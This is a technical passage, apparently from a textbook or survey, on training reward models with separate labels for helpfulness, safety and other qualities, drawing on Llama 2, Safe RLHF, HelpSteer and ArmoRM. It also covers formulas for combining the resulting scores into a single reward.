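In the safety collection, labelers also recorded whether each response was safe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the pairs. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so in most pairs the choice must have depended on the degree of harm or on some other quality. Meta left out every pair in which a labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but others may have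 come from labelers who thought the safe response was a needless refusal.

Because labelers had recorded how much better the chosen response was, Meta could use this in training. It changed the loss to

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger for a stronger preference. Suppose the chosen response already scores 2 points higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31 and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin restores some of the information about strength that a bare choice leaves out, although the gaps then no longer follow the log-odds rule. Touvron and colleagues found that it made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

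Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because earlier work had found that the two sometimes conflict, but each model learned from both kinds of comparison. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, plus helpfulness comparisons that made up about 10% of the mix. These helpfulness comparisons were particularly useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, possibly because labelers had chosen between those responses on grounds other than safety.

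The table shows how often each reward model agreed with labelers on comparisons that Meta had held back from training.

| Test comparisons | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 89.9% | 94.3% |

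Each model did better than the other on its own dimension, but the helpfulness model led by 7 points on helpfulness, while the safety model led by less than 2 points on safety. The data mixes could explain much of this difference, since the helpfulness model was trained on plenty of safety comparisons and the safety model on few helpfulness ones. They may also explain why neither model fell below chance on the other's test, whereas Anthropic's specialized reward models did in 2022.

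Meta also gave the test pairs to GPT-4 with the instruction "Choose the best answer between A and B". GPT-4 agreed with labelers on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, worse than the matching reward model in both cases. GPT-4 had neither Meta's guidelines nor Meta's training data, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the vague instruction.

Touvron and colleagues tested their two reward models against GPT-4 and two public reward models, but not against a single model trained on both kinds of label, which is the comparison needed to justify using two. They suggest that a single model would have a harder task, because it would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as judge the responses. That is plausible, but Anthropic's reward model trained on both kinds of comparison had done this reasonably well.

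### Safe RLHF: two questions about the same pair

Meta's labelers answered the helpfulness and safety questions about different prompts. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer both questions about the same pairs of responses. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a well-organized answer. Labelers should choose the second as more helpful and the first as more harmless.

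Crowdworkers first checked each of two responses against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the two responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.

The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the helpfulness rankings. On the harmlessness rankings they trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss for a pair is

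−ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁ × C₁) − ln σ(s₂ × C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two responses, and each s is +1 if labelers marked that response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe.

The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. For a safe response, its term adds 2.13 to the loss if the cost is +2, but only 0.13 if the cost is −2. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A cost of 1.5 then corresponds to an 82% chance that the response is unsafe.

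A cost therefore has a meaningful zero, unlike an ordinary reward, and adding 10 to every cost would make almost every response look unsafe. Having a meaningful zero let the researchers train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

Comparing the two sets of rankings is close to the test described at the start, because the prompts, responses and labelers stay the same while the question changes. But the cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe marks, so the two trained models differ in more than the question labelers answered.

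Dai and colleagues report that labelers agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of the harmlessness rankings. When labelers gave a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%. To see what these figures could mean, suppose each pair has one right answer and each labeler finds it independently with probability q. Two labelers agree if they are both right or both wrong, so

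agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives 81% for helpfulness, 79% for harmlessness and 74% for the overall preference. On this reading, asking separate questions reduces the share of wrong labels from about 26% to about 20%, a useful but modest improvement.

When labelers disagree about which response is better overall, much of the disagreement may come from weighing helpfulness against safety differently, not from error. If they rate each separately, they don't have to weigh one against the other, but someone else must do so later. Part of the gain in agreement therefore comes from leaving out the most contested part of the question.

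DeepSeek also separated the two dimensions for R1 in 2025, but it trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons and its safety reward model on individual responses labeled safe or unsafe. Those safety labels suit a policy that only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. They don't show which of two unsafe responses is worse, and more than a third of Meta's safety pairs contained two unsafe responses.

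### HelpSteer: five ratings for each response

NVIDIA divided helpfulness itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, wanted a dataset that records what makes one response more helpful than another. They had about 200 contractors in the United States rate each response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- helpfulness, as an overall judgment;
- correctness, meaning that the response includes all the relevant facts and no errors;
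- coherence, or how clear and consistent the writing is;
- complexity, or how much expertise someone would need to write the response;
- verbosity, or how much detail it contains.

The labeling instructions defined every rating level and gave examples. Contractors took a training course and a test on 35 sample responses, then rated each response without comparing it with others. The finished dataset contained 37,120 rated responses.

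For a second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five dimensions but had at least three people rate each response. If the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness, two more people rated the response. Labelers now saw the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to give them clearly different ratings when their quality clearly differed.

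NVIDIA measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two labelers' ratings ÷ the average squared difference expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Dimension | First round | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
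| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Better instructions probably account for some of the rise. NVIDIA clarified, for example, whether coherence covers earlier parts of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. But it also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, removed labelers who often disagreed with others, and dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed widely. It excluded about half of all annotations. Discarding disagreement automatically raises agreement, so we can't tell from the table how much of the rise came from the clearer instructions.

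A narrow question evidently doesn't guarantee high agreement, since labelers agreed least about coherence. But the low figure is a little misleading. Almost all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so even small differences between labelers look large compared with the differences between responses. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that two labelers typically differed by somewhat less than one point on each of the five dimensions.

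To train a reward model on these ratings, NVIDIA replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs five numbers, then minimized the squared difference between those numbers and the labelers' ratings. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means the same thing for every prompt, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's comparisons, which record the chosen response but no ratings.

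HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated responses, fewer than HelpSteer, and covers the same five dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't explain its advantage. HelpSteer2 also had more labelers per response, stricter filtering, more conversational prompts and responses from stronger models, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, a developer who adds dimensions to a noisy labeling process may get a worse reward model than one who asks labelers a single question carefully.

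### Training on five ratings or one

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later tested directly whether a reward model benefits from all five ratings. The paper also released overall comparisons of the HelpSteer2 response pairs. After rating both responses on the five dimensions, each labeler had chosen the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and written a justification.

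The researchers trained the same language model on different parts of these data. In the table, "Chat-Hard" is the RewardBench category that tests whether a reward model can distinguish a good response from a great one.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five dimensions | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 80.3 |
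| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 0.6 points higher than one trained on all five dimensions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that a model with one output has no conflicting objectives and needs no formula for merging five scores into one. The difference is small, about 18 pairs if every pair counted equally, and the five-dimension model did better on Chat-Hard. These results suggest that the four extra ratings didn't improve overall accuracy, but don't show that they did harm.

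If NVIDIA had saved money by asking labelers only about helpfulness, the helpfulness ratings might have been worse. The labelers also had to rate correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and rating correctness may have made them look for errors they would otherwise have missed. To test this, NVIDIA would need a second group of labelers who rated only helpfulness.

RewardBench also somewhat favors the simpler model, because it mostly tests which response is better overall, and helpfulness was the only dimension that labelers rated as an overall judgment. A developer couldn't tell from a helpfulness score whether a response is too verbose for a phone screen.

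The bottom two rows show the effect of using the strength of a preference. "Weighted" means the researchers multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how much better the chosen response was. This worked better than subtracting a margin, as Meta had done. Subtracting a margin scored 91.5, the same as ignoring strength.

Overall comparisons also captured differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labelers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Whole-number ratings are too coarse to record such small differences, but they do indicate how far apart two responses are, which an ordinary comparison does not. NVIDIA's best reward model in the study used helpfulness ratings and overall comparisons but not the other four dimensions, and it scored 94.1 after a further adjustment.

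Before filtering, agreement on overall preferences in HelpSteer2 was 0.489, slightly higher than the first-round figures for helpfulness and correctness and well above those for the other three dimensions. The rating scales differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, agreement on the overall question was unusually low. The difference is probably because helpfulness and safety often conflict on prompts about harm, while labelers usually had less to weigh up in HelpSteer2's ordinary requests.

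### Whether dimensions labeled apart are learned apart

Rating each dimension separately is useful only if the ratings contain different information. NVIDIA published each dimension's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 means two ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Dimension | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
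| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness are almost the same rating. If the ratings followed a bell-shaped distribution, the two dimensions would put two random responses in opposite orders only about 11% of the time, compared with 48% for helpfulness and verbosity.

Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness in the original HelpSteer. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness. The other three add only about 0.3 percentage points, so the 73.0% figure is a weak argument for rating all four.

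Ratings of correctness and helpfulness may be closely related because better language models tend to write responses that are both more correct and more helpful. The definitions also overlap, since a wrong answer is rarely much help. Another possible reason is the halo effect, in which one good impression raises a person's ratings of everything else. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after finding that officers who thought well of a soldier tended to rate him highly on largely unrelated qualities. A labeler who likes a response's confident tone may likewise rate it as more correct without checking the facts.

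The agreement figures provide a rough way to look for this. Suppose each labeler's personal errors affected the helpfulness and correctness ratings independently. The errors would then blur the relationship between the two, and their correlation could not exceed

√(reliability of helpfulness × reliability of correctness),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a rating that reflects the response and not the labeler. Agreement between labelers is an estimate of it. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement was about 0.79 for both dimensions. If each final rating is an average of three labelers, its reliability is about 0.92, so the limit is also about 0.92. The actual correlation was 0.943.

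The correlation in the original HelpSteer is more striking because only one person rated each response. If those labelers were about as reliable as those in the first round of HelpSteer2, the correlation could be at most 0.47, but it was 0.853. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different responses and different checks, but it suggests that something in each labeler's own view moved the two ratings together.

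Even without a halo effect, a labeler who wrongly believes that a correct fact is false can reasonably lower both ratings. NVIDIA could learn more from its existing data by comparing one labeler's helpfulness rating with another labeler's correctness rating of the same response, because an impression that only the first labeler has can't affect the second labeler's rating. Developers could also assign each dimension to different people from the start.

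In Safe RLHF, the same crowdworker ranked a pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so disgust at a harmful response could lower its helpfulness ranking despite the instruction to treat the two questions independently. Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels separately, which reduces that risk because labelers had only one set of guidelines to apply. But Meta's labelers wrote their own prompts, so the two collections don't measure how often helpfulness and safety conflict on the same pair.

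The halo effect is probably weaker for verbosity, because a high verbosity rating is neither praise nor criticism. The low correlation of 0.060 fits this, and it also gives HelpSteer2 an advantage over the datasets in which people clearly favored longer responses. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as a separate rating can learn to distinguish it from quality. The later result for helpfulness alone suggests that predicting verbosity separately was not essential with HelpSteer2, perhaps because its helpfulness ratings were so weakly related to length.

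Even when the labels are fairly distinct, a reward model may not distinguish between them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, or "heads", trained on labels from eight datasets. Five heads predict the ratings in the original HelpSteer, one predicts whether a response is safe, and others predict qualities such as honesty or code readability.

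Two of the heads predict helpfulness. One was trained on ratings from HelpSteer's human labelers and the other on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses under different instructions. The researchers considered merging similar dimensions like these but kept them separate because different judges had used different criteria, so labels with the same name may not measure the same thing.

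The training method limits how independent the heads can be. The researchers started from an existing reward model that gave a single score, removed its last layer and froze the rest. Each head's score is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers that this frozen network calculates for a response. Training on the labels for the 19 dimensions changed only the weights, so the network could not learn to detect anything new. If it had never learned to distinguish a correct answer from one that merely sounds correct, the correctness head could not do so either.

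Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most heads were highly correlated with verbosity. In the HelpSteer labels, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was only 0.256. The comparison is inexact because the researchers don't give a figure for each head, and they measured the relationship on UltraFeedback's responses, not HelpSteer's. The heads still seem to have been more strongly correlated with length than some of the labels were, as one would expect if the network detects length more easily than quality. The verbosity head at least let the researchers measure the problem and subtract a penalty from the other heads' scores.

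To judge whether a reward model has merged two dimensions, we need to know how strongly they correlated in its training labels. A high correlation between ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness heads would not be a fault in itself, because the labels they learned from already correlated at 0.853. Predicted scores may correlate even more strongly than the labels, since they leave out some of the labelers' random errors. A more convincing test would use pairs of responses that differ on one dimension and are equal on the rest, and check whether the score for that dimension differs more between the two responses than the other scores do.

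*reward-lens* (2026), which introduces tools for examining reward models, provides some evidence from inside ArmoRM. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers recorded how far through them the difference between two responses first reached half its final size. In a single-score reward model from Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through for every dimension tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and earliest for correctness, and the point at which it happened varied far more from pair to pair.

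The researchers attribute this to ArmoRM's many heads, which it combines differently for different prompts. That explanation is reasonable, but the frozen network was a single-score reward model, so the pattern can hardly reflect features the network learned from the separate labels. The pattern also doesn't show whether each head measures only the quality it is named for.

This matters when researchers use the heads as stand-ins for different human preferences. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of ArmoRM's dimensions and tested them on five dimensions, three of which were not used in training. If the heads are closely related, a policy can improve on an "unseen" dimension simply because that dimension resembles one used in training.

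ArmoRM still judges responses well overall. It scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench with an additional category, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model it started from. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat pairs. But the researchers also used ten sets of comparisons to train the part that combines the heads, so we can't credit the whole gain to the separate labels.

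### When separate labels are worth the cost

Rating two responses on five dimensions takes much more work than comparing them, because it requires ten judgments instead of one. The final HelpSteer2 data contain 10,681 pairs, or 21,362 responses. Three people rated each response on all five dimensions, which comes to about 320,000 ratings, and NVIDIA excluded about as many more.

Labeling time does not rise in proportion to the number of questions, because a labeler reads the response only once. JudgmentBench found that grading with detailed rubrics took about two and a half times as long as a simple comparison. Rating also takes less work relative to comparison as the number of responses to a prompt grows. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with its square. For nine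 responses, rating each one on five dimensions takes 45 ratings, while comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons.

HelpSteer2 shows that a small dataset can be enough. With the same language model, its roughly 10,000 pairs produced a much better RewardBench score than Anthropic's far larger set of comparisons. NVIDIA credits both label quality and the extra information in the ratings, but the good result from helpfulness ratings alone suggests that quality mattered more. With a fixed budget, getting a second or third opinion on one important question may well be more useful than asking four more questions.

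Separate labels are more useful when two dimensions often conflict and the developer may want to change the balance between them. Helpfulness and safety meet both conditions. If a developer has only overall verdicts and decides that its model refuses too much, it has to guess which verdicts depended on safety or pay for new labels. With separate labels, it can keep both sets of judgments and change how much each one counts. Separating correctness from helpfulness is much less useful for this purpose, because the two have a correlation of 0.943 and would usually favor the same response.

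A dimension can also be worth labeling when its best value is neither high nor low. NVIDIA trained some policies to write responses with requested ratings on each dimension. With the first HelpSteer dataset, it requested the maximum verbosity, 4. Responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues got better results by requesting a verbosity of 2. This change didn't require any new questions for labelers.

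## Combining several scores into one reward

Policy training needs one number for each response, so a developer with separate helpfulness and safety scores has to combine them. With separate labels, the developer decides how to weigh helpfulness against safety by choosing a formula, instead of leaving that judgment to the labeler. Every common formula can go wrong in ways that may not show until a policy has trained on the combined score.

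Suppose three responses to the same request have these scores, where 0 is worst and 1 is best:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P, detailed but risky | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Q, useful and fairly cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R, close to a refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 |

### Fixed weights

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, P wins with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, against 0.60 for Q and 0.35 for R. With equal weights, Q wins with 0.60, against 0.575 for R and 0.50 for P. Q wins only when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.47 and 0.63. P wins above that range, and R wins below it.

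Some compromise responses can't get the highest reward under any weights. If both of Q's scores were 0.5, then whatever the weights, its reward would be 0.5 and either P or R would get at least 0.53. A developer who wants such responses can't get them by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum.

NVIDIA published the weights it used with its five-rating reward model. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues calculated a "goodness score" as

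0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

This formula gives no weight to complexity or verbosity, so extra detail doesn't directly change the reward. The researchers chose the weights that best separated preferred responses from rejected ones on RewardBench prompts. RewardBench records which response is better overall, so the weights again depend on an overall judgment, this time by the people who built the benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI also fitted the weights in its Rule Based Rewards to data.

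How much each rating affects the reward depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but coherence ratings vary only about half as much as the other two. A difference of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in coherence changes the sum by 0.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness and 1.02 for correctness. Because helpfulness and correctness are almost the same rating in HelpSteer2, the formula largely rewards the one broad quality they both measure.

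Wang and colleagues used the goodness score as the reward to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The policy's score on MT Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10, rose slightly from 7.96 to 8.13, and its responses stayed about the same length. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true answers from common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions and that the policy drifted in a way that hurt its performance on them.

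### Switching between scores

For Llama 2, Meta switched between its two scores instead of adding them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is flagged or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Meta had flagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw an unsafe response. The rule gives our three responses these rewards:

| Response | Ordinary prompt | Flagged prompt |
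|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.95 |

On an ordinary prompt, the rule chooses Q because P's safety score is below the threshold, so P's helpfulness no longer counts. On a flagged prompt, the rule chooses R because only safety counts.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The flags provide some protection against the other 45%, but only on prompts that someone expected to be risky.

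The flags may also lead the policy to over-refuse, or decline requests that the developer wants it to answer. If Meta flags a request that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a wasps' nest, the policy gets no extra reward for being useful.

The switch also creates a jump in reward at the threshold. If P's safety score rose from 0.14 to 0.16 on an ordinary prompt, its reward would rise from 0.14 to 0.90. Below the threshold, the rule compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score, so an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

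DeepSeek used a simpler form of switching for R1 in 2025, where the type of prompt determined the reward. Rule-based checks scored answers to problems such as mathematics questions. For general requests, the helpfulness reward model scored responses to one set of prompts and the safety reward model to another. In our example, this rule would choose P on a helpfulness prompt and R on a safety prompt, but never Q.

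When the training algorithm compares each response only with others to the same prompt, as DeepSeek's does, routing saves the developer from having to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of safety. The developer still has to sort the prompts correctly, and the reward doesn't discourage harmful responses to prompts in the helpfulness set.

### A limit instead of a weight

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm and let the training process find the weight. Ideally, every response the policy writes would have a cost of zero or less, which their cost model treats as safe. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average:

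maximize average helpfulness reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit.

To train a policy under this limit, they used a multiplier λ, which works as an adjustable weight on cost. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy's reward is

(helpfulness reward − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ).

During training, λ changes according to

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − limit),

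where α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.04. If the average cost is 2 points above the limit, λ rises to 1.08. If it is 2 points below, λ falls to 0.92.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1, so λ = 0.25 gives weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety. If we define a response's cost as one minus its safety score, P gets the highest reward at this setting. λ rises while the policy keeps writing responses like P and the average cost stays above the limit. Q gets the highest reward once λ passes 0.6, and R does once λ passes about 1.14. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls again, which reduces the pressure to refuse.

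A limit may be easier to choose than a weight, because costs have a meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. Under the cost model, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 95% chance of being safe.

However, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others in the average. If half of a policy's responses had a cost of −10 and half had a cost of 4, the average would be −3 and the policy would meet the limit, even though half its responses were probably unsafe.

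In practice the policy became much safer. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. In the later rounds, the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone.

They also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one dimension but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

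This is good evidence that adjusting the weight is useful, but not that a limit and a weighted sum have different optimal policies. If training found the exact optimum, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would produce the same policy. The advantage must come from changing the weight as the policy improves, and from finding a suitable weight without trying many, since developers wouldn't know it in advance.

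Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers give a single overall preference on responses from the first round, then trained a policy on those labels in the usual way. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because they changed both the labeling question and the training method, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Still, the overall preferences evidently didn't produce the balance the researchers wanted.

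### Weights that depend on the prompt

A weight that suits a question about explosives may be a poor choice for a question about algebra. For ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small "gating network" that reads the prompt and chooses the weights:

reward = sum over all dimensions of g(prompt) × adjusted score.

The weights g are never negative and always add up to 1. The researchers wanted safety to have a large weight on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses, and a small one on mathematics problems. In our example, R would have the highest reward, 0.80, with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, but P would have the highest if the two weights were swapped.

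The network sets the weights from the prompt alone, so if an innocent prompt gets a low weight on safety, the weight stays low even when the response is dangerous. Meta's threshold covers this case, at least when the safety score falls below it.

Because most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, weights that can't be negative would have passed that preference on to the reward. The researchers corrected each score first:

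adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score.

Here λ is a fixed number for each dimension, unrelated to the multiplier in Safe RLHF. The researchers chose it so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on the responses in UltraFeedback. This in effect gives verbosity a negative weight. It removes all of the correlation, including any part that reflects useful detail, and the correlation could return when a policy writes responses unlike those in UltraFeedback.

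The researchers trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten sets of comparisons, keeping the rest of ArmoRM frozen. The developer has separate scores for 19 dimensions, but their weights depend on which responses the labelers in those datasets preferred, and the labelers' reasons are as unclear as before. A developer who wanted a particular policy on risky prompts would need to train on comparisons that follow it or set the weights by hand.

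In RewardBench's safety category, ArmoRM scored 92.2, against 87.8 for the single-score reward model it started from. On ordinary chat it did slightly worse, scoring 96.9 against 99.4. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, but their published comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so we can't tell from it how much the gating network helped.

### Scores on different scales

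The scores in our example all run from 0 to 1, but real reward models use very different scales. In the tests for *reward-lens*, the gap between two responses was typically 4 to 10 points for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer added the two scores with equal weights, ArmoRM would have almost no influence. For example, if the gap were 7 points from Skywork and 0.06 from ArmoRM, Skywork would account for over 99% of the total.

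Even reward models from the same project can produce scores with very different ranges. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models predict ratings from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues' best reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose last stage of training used comparisons, gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.50 to 2.654.

A common remedy is to normalize each score before combining them:

normalized score = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation.

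After normalization, every dimension varies by a similar amount, so the weights roughly reflect how much each dimension affects the reward. But normalization can exaggerate trivial differences. If nearly all responses to ordinary prompts have safety scores around 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a drop from 0.98 to 0.97 counts as much as a drop of one standard deviation in helpfulness. The averages used for normalization also go out of date as the policy changes.

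Meta and NVIDIA both normalized the reward after combining the scores. This gives the reward a suitable size relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it doesn't change the balance between helpfulness and safety. Before normalizing, Meta converted its scores from the 0-to-1 scale to log-odds. This stretches differences near the ends of the scale without changing which response has the higher reward. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 becomes 2.40 points, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.59 becomes 0.36.

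The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score can differ from prompt to prompt because training on comparisons fixes only the gaps between scores. This doesn't affect a weighted sum used to compare responses to the same prompt, but it can make a threshold unreliable. If the safety scores for one prompt are all 2 points higher than those for another, the same cutoff will be stricter on one prompt than on the other. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF help prevent this by fixing the zero point. Meta checked its threshold against labeled responses, which shows how well the threshold worked on average but not on each kind of prompt.

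### One score making up for another

Even with well-matched scales, a weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension offset a failure on another. P won under weights of 0.8 and 0.2 although it was almost certainly unsafe. Raising the weight on safety fixes that example, but a dangerous response could still win if it were more helpful or more carefully written.

Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed a transformation in 2024 that limits such trades. For each dimension, the developer picks a reference score that counts as acceptable, then calculates

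transformed score = ln σ(score − reference score)

and adds up the results. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(score − reference score) is the probability that the response beats the reference on that dimension. If we treat the dimensions as independent, adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every dimension.

If the scores in our example are these probabilities, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 for P, 0.36 for Q and 0.19 for R, so Q wins. If the developer weights the logarithms by 0.8 and 0.2, Q still wins narrowly, with a total of −0.51 against −0.54 for P and −1.30 for R. The rule would also choose the compromise with two scores of 0.5 that no weighted sum could pick, because that compromise has a combined probability of 0.25.

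The transformation works because each extra point matters less as a score rises. When a score is 3 points below its reference, another point adds almost 1 to the transformed score. When it is 3 points above, another point adds less than 0.05. Improving the policy's weakest dimension therefore raises the reward more than improving its strongest one. This should also reduce the incentive to push a score far beyond the range where the reward model is reliable.

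The developer still has to choose a reference for each dimension, and a poor choice can undo much of the benefit. If the safety reference is so low that almost every response beats it, the policy will gain little reward for becoming safer. The transformation also doesn't rule out any response, so one with a poor safety score can still receive the highest reward if the alternatives are worse.

### Adding a weak reward model

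When a developer combines scores, errors in any of the reward models can affect the result. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this using one reward model that gives a single overall score and another that predicts several ratings. They expected the ratings to make the reward harder to exploit, because a policy would have to do well on several qualities at once.

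They trained small reward models on Skywork comparisons and HelpSteer2 ratings, then tested them on prompts from a different source. In one test, they trained a policy with reinforcement learning. In the other, they sampled up to 405 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They judged both results with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

When the researchers averaged the outputs of the two reward models, quality rose steadily as the reward increased, and the combination did better than two existing methods for preventing exploitation. But when they picked the best of many samples, the combination did worse than an ordinary single-score reward model. They attribute this to the model that predicted ratings, which had far less training data.

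Their remedy was to train both kinds of output on one shared network, with the loss

Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on ratings.

This worked better than the other methods in both tests. Surprisingly, the overall score on its own did about as well as an average that included the predicted ratings. The labels for separate dimensions seem to have been useful mainly during training, where they helped the network learn relevant features.

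Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

average predicted rating ≥ c × overall score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A response with a high overall score therefore can't have a very low average rating, provided that ε is small. But the proof assumes that the ratings and the overall preference tend to point in the same direction. That is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but much less so for helpfulness and safety on a dangerous request. And a decent average is compatible with a terrible rating on one dimension, which is exactly the failure that a safety limit is meant to prevent.

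Using a plain average is also a choice of weights. In HelpSteer2, it would reward verbosity as much as correctness, whereas NVIDIA gave verbosity no weight in its own formula.

### A reward for users' reactions

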